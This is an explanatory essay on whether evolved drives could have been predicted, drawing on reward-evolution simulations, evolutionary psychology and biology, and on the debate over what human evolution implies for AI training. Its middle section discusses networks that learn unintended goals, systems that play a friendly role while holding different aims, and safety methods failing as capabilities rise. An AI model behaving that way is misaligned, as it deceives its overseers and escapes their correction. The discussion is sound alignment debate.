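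The reward could depend only on whether the animal was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 different ways of assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations, and ran each for lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The following values gave the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

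The top row matters most, because the animal is hungry nearly all the time. The best reward gives a hungry animal 0.04 less if it is also thirsty, which makes thirst unpleasant even though only hunger counts towards fitness. Every reward that beat the best one that did not depend on thirst penalised thirst in this way. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the animal kept drinking and didn't eat often enough. With the best reward, it learned to walk back and forth between the food and the water. It had to learn their locations afresh in each lifetime, but the value of water was the same in every lifetime and so could be part of the reward.

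The bottom row looks odd because, just after a meal, the animal gets more reward for being thirsty than for not being thirsty. Such moments are so rare that Singh, Lewis and Barto ignore them when measuring the penalty. The reward values for these moments probably made little difference to fitness, so the search had little basis for choosing among them. The sweet receptor's response to molecules that no ancestor ate is a similar case. A forecaster can derive what an animal should want in common situations, but fitness may barely constrain what it wants in rare ones.

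Two further experiments produced something like play and curiosity. In one, food was hidden in boxes and escaped unless the animal ate it just after opening the box. In one version of this experiment, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 rewards still made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than doing nothing, so the animal spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes and had already learned how to open them when the food appeared.

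In the other experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird couldn't see worms from a distance, and it planned as though its current observations told it everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before. Singh and colleagues report that in 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm, while a bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and doing things the bird hadn't done recently a weight of 0.989. A bird with that reward ate about 409 worms.

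That result is the best evidence here that theory can predict a drive with no obvious connection to survival. It also shows how much the prediction depends on the animal's mind. The bird needed a strong taste for novelty because its picture of the world was wrong in a particular way. A bird that remembered where it had already looked might have needed a much weaker one. The forecaster may study the nervous systems of ancestral animals, but would find it difficult to work out their errors of reasoning from them.

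### From models to human motives

Psychologists have applied the same kind of reasoning to people, mostly without the mathematics. *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues, 2010) revises the pyramid that the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943, which has bodily needs at the bottom and the fulfilment of creative potential at the top. The new version has seven motives: immediate physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting.

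On this view, each motive derives from a problem that ancestors faced repeatedly. Fear should be easily triggered, like a smoke alarm, because fleeing from nothing usually does less harm than ignoring a real threat. Foragers who share food help one another through bad spells, which gives people a reason to want to belong to a group. Copying a skilled hunter or boat-builder is quicker than learning by trial and error, and people do favours for those they want to learn from, so being admired is useful. The last three motives follow from the order of life stages, since an animal has to grow before it can mate and mate before it can care for young.

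The first two motives on the list are close to what the models produce. The grid experiment covers hunger and thirst, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people should especially fear dangers they can't safely learn about from experience. The social motives have much less support from the models. The simulated animals live alone, so they can't form groups or gain status. Rayo and Robson come closest, with an extension of their model in which people want to keep up with what others choose. The arguments for affiliation and status are plausible, but nobody in these papers has calculated that a creature in ancestral conditions would do better with those desires than without them.

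Kenrick and colleagues also rely on knowing what people are like. They start from Maslow's list of needs, and they explain that evolutionary theorists take a recurring pattern of behaviour as a sign that selection favoured whatever produces it. A forecaster can't reason from behaviour back to selection in this way, because the behaviour hasn't been observed yet.

*Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* (Aunger, Foster and Curtis, 2021) uses a list that comes closer to a forecast. Its fifteen motives are derived from the kinds of behaviour people need to survive and reproduce in the human way of life. All seven of Kenrick's motives have counterparts on the list. For example, love serves to keep a mate, and nurture covers parenting. The additional motives include disgust, hoarding, justice, curiosity and play. Justice means wanting to punish people who behave antisocially,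 which is close to the revenge in Belrose's example. Kenrick's list has nothing quite like it, and neither list has empathy as a separate motive.

The overlap gives some support to the view that the main drives are predictable, though both groups are human and were reasoning about humans. The differences weaken that support, because the two groups used the same theory and one arrived at twice as many motives as the other. Aunger and colleagues note that psychologists still don't agree on how many motives there are or what they are. They asked 510 people in the United Kingdom to respond to 150 statements, expecting the answers to fall into fifteen groups. The model they had registered in advance scored 0.317 on a measure of fit for which they required at least 0.9. They then dropped the comfort motive and concluded that the other fourteen exist. Even a good fit would have shown only that the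 motives are distinct in British adults today, not that someone could have deduced them without meeting a person.

### What the forecaster would have to supply

The computer experiments make prediction look easier than it is, because the researchers chose which features of the world the reward could depend on. In the grid experiment, those features were only hunger and thirst. The search had to determine how much thirst should matter, but the researchers had already supplied thirst as a variable. In the worm experiment, Singh and colleagues included a measure of how recently the bird had done something because they suspected that systematic exploration would help. They also set the rate at which boxes closed so that visiting both would work better than waiting at one. These are sensible ways to demonstrate a principle, but a forecaster would have to identify the relevant features herself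 and couldn't adjust the environment.

For some drives this is not a serious problem. Anyone who knows that animals die without water will think of thirst, and anyone who knows that human infants are helpless for years will think of parental care. The forecaster can also observe other species, which is a better source of ideas than theory alone. Under some conditions hungry rats explore new places before they eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to explore. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. After seeing this, a forecaster would list curiosity even if she had never thought of the worm experiment. If she could observe other primates, she could probably list most of Kenrick's seven motives as well, though she would be relying partly on observation rather than on the theory.

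The strength of each drive would be much harder to predict. In the grid experiment, a penalty for thirst helped only within a narrow range, which the researchers found by running thousands of simulated lives with known rules and an exact measure of fitness. No one has comparable figures for human ancestors. Predicting behaviour requires knowing these strengths, because people constantly have to choose between things they want. A forecaster who correctly listed both parental care and status still would not have known which of them a person would put first.

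The forecaster would have the most trouble predicting wants that are prominent in humans but have no clear equivalent in their relatives. Kenrick and colleagues, for example, leave creative striving off their list because they argue that people who make music or art are mostly pursuing status and mates, whether or not they know it. They also consider whether creative striving is a by-product. The forecaster would have had to choose between these explanations, while someone explaining human behaviour afterwards can keep both open.

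## The view that evolution says little about trained networks

Most of the AI researchers who dispute how much the forecaster could have predicted apply their answer to AI, whichever side they take. A third group objects to this. They think natural selection gave people their wants by a process so unlike the training of a neural network that developers can learn almost nothing about their own systems from the human case, however predictable human drives were.

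### A learning process inside a selection process

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, contains very many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Developers train it by gradient descent. A computer runs the network on a batch of examples, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have given a better result, and moves each one a little in the better direction. People use the resulting network after a great many batches.

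Selection changed how common different genes were, rather than adjusting a brain directly as training adjusts a network. The genes built a brain with some rewards wired in, such as the pleasure of sweetness, and the brain then learned for a lifetime. When a person died, everything her brain had learned was lost except what other people had learned from her.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) estimates that a brain updating itself only twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while selection takes a single step. The genome is also small, with three billion bases that hold about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, according to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement. Gradient descent sets billions or trillions of parameters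 directly.

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview, Pope matches up the parts of the two processes:

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Sets up the learning** | Genome | Training code |
| **Stores what the learner has learned** | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| **Applies it to the present situation** | Activity of neurons | Activations (values the network computes as it runs) |

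Selection works on the top row and gradient descent on the middle one. Pope adds two qualifications. Genes wire up a few behaviours directly, such as regulating the heartbeat and probably the reflex of pulling a hand away from a hot stove. They also influence what people come to value by building the reward circuits, but they don't set those values directly.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare natural selection to training a program whose job is to train networks. They argue that it would be unsurprising if a network trained by that program had quirks that don't follow from the program's objective. But they think this tells us very little about how well someone could predict a network trained directly, if they knew its objective and its data.

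This is a good reason not to infer from the unpredictability of human wants that trained networks are unpredictable too. It would be a reason to expect networks to be predictable only if the extra stage were the main thing that made human wants hard to foresee.

### Gazelle meat and ice cream

Pope objects to Yudkowsky's ice cream example because it treats people as if they had trained on the savannah and then moved to the modern world, and no living person did. A forager's child learned to seek out gazelle meat because eating it set off her reward circuits, and a child today, with much the same circuits, learns to seek out ice cream in the same way. These are two training runs of one design on different data. Two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one system does when its surroundings change, so Pope thinks the usual comparison with human evolution makes AI training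 look less reliable than it is.

He thinks the appeal of ice cream is easy to explain. People who eat something rewarding become more inclined to eat it again, and sellers make money by inventing foods that have this effect strongly. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't reward a system for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because the reward often comes from another trained model whose creators don't know exactly what it will reward.

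The point about two training runs is weaker than it looks, though. Someone who first tastes ice cream at forty may well come to like it too, without a new generation growing up with it. People can acquire new tastes because they never stop learning from reward, as Pope himself says. His distinction therefore applies to a network whose weights stay fixed once it is in use. A system that went on learning from reward could come to pursue things that were absent from its original training, as people did with ice cream.

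Pope also thinks selection could not have made people want genetic fitness, since no reward could attach ancestral humans' wants to a concept they didn't have. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by only shaping the fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. An AI system will presumably have a concept of human values during training, so training could in principle attach its goals to that concept.

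Yudkowsky and Soares would agree about the ancestors, but they doubt that having the concept is enough to make it a goal. As *Deep Differences* points out, a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. Pope's argument depends on training turning the concept into a goal, and we can't tell from the human case whether it does.

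### Cars with landmines for hubcaps

Pope goes further and argues that developers should take no lessons from evolution. He imagines a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because its owners are insane space clowns who fit landmines in place of hubcaps. Other manufacturers learn nothing from this about the safety of their own cars.

Pope mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often cite the sudden rise of human technology. Pope attributes that rise to culture, which let each generation keep some of what the previous one had learned. To repeat it by the same route, a developer would have to create a learner whose objective left out what the developer wanted, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process that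 created it, and let it run unsupervised. Researchers have tried two-stage training, but on a far smaller scale. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner stage than in the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

Pope argues persuasively that AI developers won't repeat evolution's extreme imbalance. But the landmines explain only why EVO-Inc.'s cars explode, and another manufacturer still has to check its own cars for different faults. One of his conditions is also less unusual than the others, because developers often reward something easy to measure that only correlates with what they want. This can happen in a one-stage process as well as a two-stage one.

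### Learning that lending at interest is wrong

Barnett and colleagues argue that gradient descent is more like growing up than like selection, since a brain that learns and a network in training both change the connections that produce behaviour. They give the example of a person raised in a culture where everyone thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest. One can predict very reliably that this person will think so too.

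There is also far more evidence about upbringing than about evolution, because billions of children have grown up under many different customs, whereas humans evolved only once.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Human Values Are Contingent* that the way culture shaped people depended on the exact makeup of their brains, and that a different species would have reacted differently to the same history. Developers therefore can't expect good results just from raising an AI like a child. This is a serious problem for the example, because we can predict what the child will think from knowing how human children respond to the adults around them, and a network may respond differently.

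The example also leaves open what the child has learned. She may believe that interest harms the poor, that God forbids it, or that decent people don't do what their neighbours condemn. Her upbringing fits all three. If she later moves to a city full of banks, she might approve of a loan at interest between two rich merchants if her concern is the poor, object to it if her concern is God's law, and stop objecting to interest altogether if her concern is what the neighbours condemn. Barnett and colleagues can therefore predict her opinion at home much more confidently than her opinion in the city.

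In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman disputes the comparison between training and growing up. He points out that networks, unlike people, have separate phases for training and use, and that developers train broadly capable models on text from the whole internet. Pope says he doesn't find human learning especially informative about AI, only much more informative than evolution.

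### The genome as training code

Byrnes had made a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can learn and reason about any subject. He compares the genome to the code for training a program to play Pac-Man, a human lifetime to running that code, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained program. Nothing in the comparison corresponds to evolution, because engineers write the code.

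He was arguing against the idea that an automated search would design an AGI from scratch and leave its programmers unable to say how it worked. Such searches, he says, are good for producing programs that need little computing power to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms fit neither description, because they can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple principles that people can work out for themselves.

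Unlike Pope, Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring. Engineers who write a good learning algorithm still have to give it rewards, and he expects them to start with easy, obvious ones and continue by trial and error. He thinks it will be very hard to get the right goals into the system whether engineers or an automated search designs it, and he has no idea which approach would make safe AI easier to build. He also expects an AGI to keep learning while it is in use, which people need to do even to follow a conversation. It could then discover options that nobody had considered when choosing its rewards, which is how humans surprised Ev.

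The human case is still relevant to AI under the training-code comparison, but the comparison means that developers should pay less attention to how selection arrived at the drives and more to what people with those drives came to want. Pope and Byrnes both look at that evidence, and Byrnes is more worried by it.

### What a narrow genome may have been good for

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection shaped a small genome and that gradient descent adjusts every parameter. In *Deep Differences* they argue that this difference makes the outlook for AI worse. Ancestral humans did better if they looked like good friends. A genome has no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them look like good ones. Honesty may have a similar origin, since people had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie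 was safe. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it has less need for shortcuts like real friendship and honesty.

This argument depends on selection preferring simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. Pope sees no reason to expect that. If researchers trained one network by simulated evolution and another by gradient descent, he wouldn't confidently predict which would learn the simpler solution, and he notes that gradient descent strongly favours simple ones. Researchers could run that comparison, although it wouldn't reproduce the bottleneck of a genome that has to build a brain.

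The argument also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's use of the human case. They say that if evolution ran again from around the jellyfish, the results would almost certainly be different. If so, humans are just one of the outcomes evolution could have produced. Gradient descent is also a substantially different process from evolution. Humans still show that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another, but not how often this will happen in trained networks or how far the networks' goals will stray from what they were trained for.

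According to Yudkowsky and Soares, evolution and gradient descent are still alike in that both blindly adjust a system's internals to get the required behaviour. Gradient descent has no separate test for the right motive. Once an internal arrangement scores well, there is little pressure to replace it, much as the squirrel's urge to hide nuts spread without any understanding of winter. Often several goals would produce the same good score. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that many possible goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, but would lead to very different behaviour in new situations.

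Barnett and colleagues reply that one could raise the same suspicion about anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but in their view nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. This is sensible advice about colleagues because we have long experience of people who do such things, but we have much less experience of what produces friendly behaviour in a network.

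The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place instead of to the coin is more relevant here than the cookies. Gradient descent adjusted the agent's parameters directly, with no genome in between, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. But anyone who noticed that the coin never moved could have guessed what might go wrong.

### Would the argument condemn our own descendants?

Hanson objects instead that the argument from evolution would apply to human descendants as much as to machines. He divides all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them". Selection or training will change them, so by the book's reasoning we can't predict what they will want. They will also be much more powerful than we are, so the same reasoning implies that we should expect them to kill us and should prevent them from ever existing.

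Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it may change faster, or because its desires are easier to reshape. He answers that culture also changes people's values quickly and makes them quite pliable. He doesn't see why the speed of change should be measured in clock time rather than by how much the creatures involved live through. He also doubts that people must exert all their influence over AI at the start, since they could have a long time to respond to its behaviour and reward what they like.

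Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the review that good things will last if beings who enjoy life deliberately make other beings who enjoy it. Engineers who know what they are doing can alter an engine's design and keep it running, even though most ways of banging iron together don't make a working engine and random changes to the blueprint will ruin it.

This answers the charge that the argument rules out all change. It deals less well with Hanson's examples, because nobody designs how a culture's values shift over centuries. Yudkowsky could add that human descendants will inherit human drives, which limits how far they are likely to drift, and that an AI system won't inherit them. The engine comparison also leaves it unclear whether AI training counts as design or as random change. Developers choose the data and test the results, so their changes are hardly random. But they can't read a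 network's parameters as an engineer reads a blueprint, so they can't be sure what else a change has done.

### A record of predictions

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about present systems, but their own view needs the same kind of test. Researchers could study a network's training data and rewards, write down which goals it has probably picked up, and then put it in situations where those goals would lead to different behaviour. If such predictions usually came true, developers could stop worrying about the ice cream example, even if nobody could have foreseen that humans would like ice cream. If they usually failed, the fact that gradient descent adjusts every parameter would not be very reassuring.

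Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They say this happened because the company released models, observed problems and patched them, so the improvement doesn't show how many of those problems anyone had predicted from the training.

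## Whether evolutionary theory has predicted behaviour before it was observed

Everyone who argues about whether human drives were predictable already knows what the drives are. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, so it means little that a liking for sugar or a concern for status now seems obvious. Predictions that biologists made before anyone had observed the behaviour are better evidence. Some are impressive, and nearly all of those are about animals other than humans.

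### Knowing how it turned out

Psychologists call this tendency hindsight bias. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each of these four groups was given a different outcome, so three of them read something false.

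Among the English-speaking students, those who had read only the account gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had also read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding averages were 21 and 38 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, the students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher chance than those who had read only the account, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

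The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. According to the account, the British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won thought this very relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it much less so. Similarly, someone explaining why humans were bound to love music could easily pick out the facts about ancestral life that point towards it.

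Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable, because the outcome is evidence about what was going on. But when Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they largely failed, rating the outcome they had been given 9.2 points higher on average. Another 94 students, asked to guess the answers of people who didn't know the outcome, made much the same mistake.

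Replications of the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists a 2021 study of 890 people that found a clear effect (0.6 standard deviations) and two failed replications. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025, *Hindsight Bias*) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an estimated effect of only 0.12. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies found the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases, and that warning people about it makes no discernible difference. If so, someone who already knows the human drives can't make a fair forecast of them just by trying to be careful.

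### A mammal that lives like a termite

In a eusocial species, one or a few females breed while the rest of the colony works and helps raise their young. In the early 1970s biologists knew of such colonies among ants, bees, wasps and termites, but not in any vertebrate. Hamilton had suggested that ants, bees and wasps became eusocial so often because the way they inherit genes makes a worker more closely related to her sisters than she would be to her own young. The entomologist Richard Alexander argued in 1974 that parental care mattered more, because it let parents turn some of their young into helpers. His critics replied that birds and mammals also care for their young, so some of them should be eusocial too.

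Alexander responded by working out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like. Braude (1997), in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality*, sets out the reasoning in twelve points. Alexander started with primitive termites, which nest inside logs. Their nest is safe, they can enlarge it, and they can reach plenty of nearby food with little risk. Few logs could hold a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would have to live underground. That suggested a mammal, probably a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, since animals that live on small roots and grubs do better feeding alone. Its main predator would be something like a snake, which could enter the burrow but be stopped by one or a few heroic defenders. Plants store water and food in large tubers in parts of the tropics with wet and dry seasons, and hard clay would keep out predators that dig.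 These conditions suggested that the animal would live in the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

Alexander described this animal in lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. At the last lecture Braude lists, in Flagstaff, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him he had given a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, and suggested he contact Jennifer Jarvis, who had studied the species in Africa. Nobody knew anything about the species' social life at the time.

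In Science News' *Naked and Not*, Jarvis recalls being puzzled that she never seemed to catch a breeding female and that her captive animals fought all the time. While corresponding with Alexander, she realised that each colony had a single breeding female, who was almost always the last to enter a trap, and that the captives were fighting to take her place. Jarvis published the finding in 1981.

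This is a real success, though there are reasons to discount it a little. Braude was writing two decades later, and he cites lectures for the prediction rather than anything Alexander published at the time. Jarvis also knew what Alexander expected, and *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat* (Gadagkar, 2021) credits his lectures with influencing her. Her prior knowledge seems a less serious problem, since other researchers have repeatedly confirmed that a colony normally has one breeding female.

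Braude compares Alexander's prediction to the prediction of Neptune, which two astronomers inferred from the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified the planet. Unlike the astronomers, Alexander described what a eusocial vertebrate would be like without saying that one existed. Zoologists had also known the naked mole-rat since the 1840s, so most of the twelve points in his description matched known facts about it. The new finding was that an animal fitting the description had a queen.

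Some details are still in dispute. Alexander expected the animal to live entirely underground, but *Surprisingly long survival of premature conclusions about naked mole-rat biology* (Braude, Holtze and colleagues, 2021) reports that some naked mole-rats travel above ground and settle more than two kilometres from home. In a reply, *The naked truth*, other specialists doubt that this is common. They also point out that the species isn't eusocial under the strictest definitions, because its workers don't form fixed castes before they mature, and a female worker can start to breed if she leaves the colony. Still, fewer than 1 per cent of the animals in laboratory colonies ever reproduced, so the species is close enough to termites for the prediction to count.

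It is less clear that Alexander was right about the reasons. He emphasised plentiful food, which lets a large group live together without much competition. Jarvis and two colleagues emphasise how hard the food is to find. Rain is unreliable, the animals can dig far only while the ground is wet, and one that digs alone has a poor chance of reaching a tuber in time. Both could be true, since a large tuber feeds many animals once they find it. But other African mole-rats also live underground, and some are solitary, so a forecaster who knew only that an animal lived underground in Africa and ate roots could not have been sure it would have a queen.

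### How many sons a wasp should have

Hamilton made a much more precise prediction in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967). Most animals produce about as many sons as daughters. The usual explanation is that if one sex becomes rare, its members have more young on average, so parents who produce more of that sex have more grandchildren until the numbers are even again. Hamilton saw that this fails when brothers compete with one another for mates. Many parasitic wasps lay their eggs in or on another insect, and in some species the offspring mate where they hatch, before the females fly away. If only one mother has laid eggs there, her sons can mate only with their sisters, so she should produce just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

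When *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place, the best share of sons is

(*n* − 1) / 2*n*.

The formula gives a share of sons of one quarter for two mothers and two fifths for five. For a single mother it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. The share approaches one half as the number of mothers grows.

Suppose two wasps each lay 20 eggs, and each has 10 sons and 10 daughters. Each passes on her genes through her 10 daughters and through the average of 10 females her sons mate with, for a total of 20. If one of them instead has 5 sons and 15 daughters, her sons are a third of the males, so they mate with a third of the 25 females, or about 8.3, and her total rises to 23.3. If the other wasp does the same, both reach 30, and neither can raise her total by having more or fewer sons.

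The general case works in the same way. If the other mothers' share of sons is *x* and one mother's is *y*, her success is proportional to

(1 − *y*) + *y* · [(1 − *y*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *x*)] / [*y* + (*n* − 1)*x*].

The first term counts her daughters, and the second counts the females that her sons mate with. When *x* and *y* both equal (*n* − 1) / 2*n*, she can't gain by changing her share. The exact figures for wasps are slightly lower, about 21 per cent for two mothers and 38 per cent for five, because inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons.

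Hamilton already knew of many insects and mites in which brothers mate with sisters and males are scarce, so he didn't predict that pattern in advance. But he could not have known the results of experiments that nobody had done yet. John Werren later did them with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. When a female lays alone, only about one in ten of her offspring is male. The share of males rises towards one half as more females lay together, roughly as Hamilton's formula predicts.

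Werren (1980) also tested a less obvious case, in which a second female finds a pupa that already has another wasp's eggs on it. If she adds only a few eggs, her sons will hatch among many females that aren't their sisters, so she should have mostly sons. If she lays as many eggs as the first wasp did, she should have a much smaller share of sons. The wasps' sex ratios closely followed the predicted curve. This match is hard to attribute to hindsight, because the theory predicted a specific ratio for each case and the wasps could easily have produced a different one.

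### When fathers do more of the caring

Robert Trivers predicted which sex would compete for mates. In *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (1972), he defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving and leaves the parent less able to invest in others. If females invest more, each male can gain a lot from extra matings, so males compete for females and females can be choosy. Trivers expected the roles to reverse in species whose males invest more.

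Some of the evidence was old. Darwin had already described birds such as phalaropes, in which the females are brighter and court the males, who then sit on the eggs. Darryl Gwynne (1981) found a newer case in Mormon crickets. The male gives his mate a packet of food weighing about a quarter as much as he does, and females struggle with one another to reach a calling male, who often rejects the lighter ones. Gwynne and Leigh Simmons (1990) changed the roles experimentally by keeping Australian bushcrickets in cages with different amounts of food. When food was scarce, the male's gift was worth more and the females competed for the males, whereas the males competed for the females when food was plentiful.

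Seahorses don't fit Trivers's rule well. The male carries the eggs in a pouch until they hatch, but males still compete for mates more than females do. Tim Clutton-Brock and Amanda Vincent (1991) argued that the sex that could produce young faster with unlimited mates competes more. A male seahorse can be ready for a new brood before a female has a new batch of eggs, so males wait for females. This correction is sensible, but someone who applied Trivers's rule to seahorses in 1972 would have made the wrong prediction.

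### Explanations that came afterwards

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised a different use of evolutionary theory. They said that biologists tended to divide an animal into separate traits and invent a use for each. If one use proved wrong, the biologists invented another, and they often accepted a story merely because it was plausible. Critics call such explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales, like the one about how the leopard got his spots. Gould and Lewontin compared some traits to the spandrels of a church, the tapering spaces left over where arches meet under a dome. Artists decorate these spaces, but builders did not make the arches to provide them.

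The complaint applies to much of what people say about human drives, though not to Werren's wasps. In Clearer Thinking's *Is evolutionary psychology just a bunch of "just so" stories?* (2023), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller calls the worry legitimate but overblown. He says that researchers in his field list the detailed features a supposed adaptation should have, then collect data to see whether it has them. He also says that most proposed evolutionary hypotheses have failed.

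This is a good answer to the charge that nobody can test such ideas. It is less encouraging for the forecaster, who would have used the same sort of reasoning without being able to check it. But the failure rate doesn't measure how often she would be wrong, because researchers spend their time testing doubtful ideas and not obvious ones, such as that hungry people like food.

Miller's best example of a failed prediction came from colleagues at his university, about twenty years before the interview. They argued that on the days when a woman can conceive, she should care more about signs of good genes in a man and less about whether he will stay and help. They drew on evidence from thousands of species, and Miller thought the logic was fairly ironclad. But the shifts were weaker than expected, and he no longer teaches that they are large. In one of the biggest tests, Benedict Jones and colleagues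 (2018) repeatedly measured the hormones of 584 women and found no compelling evidence that their preference for masculine faces changed with their hormone levels.

The women's preferences could have changed for the reason the theory gave, but apparently they don't change, or not by much. Perhaps ancestral women gained too little from such a shift, or perhaps no suitable mutation arose. A forecaster who knew how other animals behave would probably also have wrongly predicted the shift.

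Behaviour that people share everywhere isn't reliable evidence of an evolved drive, either. Miller borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that people all over the world throw spears pointed end first. They don't need a special instinct for that, because anyone who can make a tool and learn from experience will soon find out which end works.

The philosopher Subrena Smith makes a more radical objection in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020). She argues that to explain a present behaviour as an adaptation, a psychologist has to show that the mental mechanism behind it descends from one that ancestors had, and that it still does what it was selected to do. Ancestral minds left no fossils, and people could have learned much of what they now do. Smith concludes that nobody can match present mechanisms to ancestral ones, and that evolutionary psychology as its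 founders conceived it is therefore impossible.

Evolutionary psychologists reply that biologists make the same kind of inference about bodies. Nobody has seen an ancestral heart, but everyone accepts that it pumped blood. Evolutionary psychologists can also compare human minds with those of other apes, and compare people across many societies. These replies work well for hunger and fear, which humans share with many animals and which probably haven't changed their function, but less well for something like a taste for jokes. Miller himself regrets that every other upright ape with a large brain is extinct, because those species would have been the most informative comparisons.

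Smith's objection matters less for a prediction than for an explanation. Werren didn't need to know about the minds of ancestral wasps to count sons. If the forecaster had predicted that people would want revenge on those who hurt them, we could check that today without knowing exactly which part of the mind the desire comes from. We would need the match Smith requires only to claim that the forecaster's reasoning was also correct.

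### Predicting the wants of aliens

A forecaster can't observe aliens or their relatives, so she has to rely on assumptions about their environment. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow and Hanson debated such predictions in 2014 in Cato Unbound, an online magazine. Barkow had suggested several. If aliens became intelligent partly by competing for mates, they may try to impress us with art. If groups of them preyed on each other, they will tend to distrust outsiders. If their ancestors fought a rival intelligent species, they may automatically hate every other intelligent species. If they don't know whose children are whose, they can't have hereditary classes.

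Each of these depends on a condition about the species' social history rather than its climate or food. Barkow described what would follow from various pasts, but he couldn't say which past any real aliens had.

Hanson objected that Barkow was looking at the wrong environment, because any aliens we meet are likely to be millions or billions of years more advanced than we are, and selection will have fitted them to the conditions they live in now. He therefore expected them to be patient, to be selfish on behalf of whatever units they reproduce by, and to decide case by case whether friendliness or hostility served them better. He also expected them to have given up sexual reproduction, because people who design software hardly ever do it by mixing random parts of two earlier programs. But he thought a species that gained complete control of its own evolution early on might keep its original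 character for ever.

Barkow replied in *Evolution Won't Go Away* that species change because of selection, not because time passes, and that sharks have been around for 450 million years. A technological species can adapt its surroundings to itself instead of adapting to them. It could also redesign its own mind, but he doubted that it would want to, since its children would then be aliens to it. People use biotechnology and plastic surgery to make themselves healthier and better-looking. He bet that in a million years human lives will still revolve around sex and status. He also saw no reason why very old aliens should treat their enemies subtly, because ancient xenophobes might have become efficient at extermination.

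Barkow and Hanson accepted the same theory but reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same imaginary aliens. They disagreed mainly about whether selection would go on changing what the aliens wanted once they had advanced technology. This disagreement matters less for humans today, because selection has had so little time to change our drives since farming began. Hanson granted that Barkow's approach might make sense for aliens a thousand years ahead of us.

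### Old conditions and new ones

The successful predictions were about what animals do in conditions like those in which they evolved. The wasps in Werren's laboratory laid eggs beside one another, as wasps had long done in nature. Allen Herre (1987) studied fig wasps, whose mothers die inside the fig and can be counted there. He found that a species' share of sons came closest to the predicted figure when the number of mothers in a fig was one that the species met most often. The theory would therefore have been less accurate about a wasp in an unusual situation.

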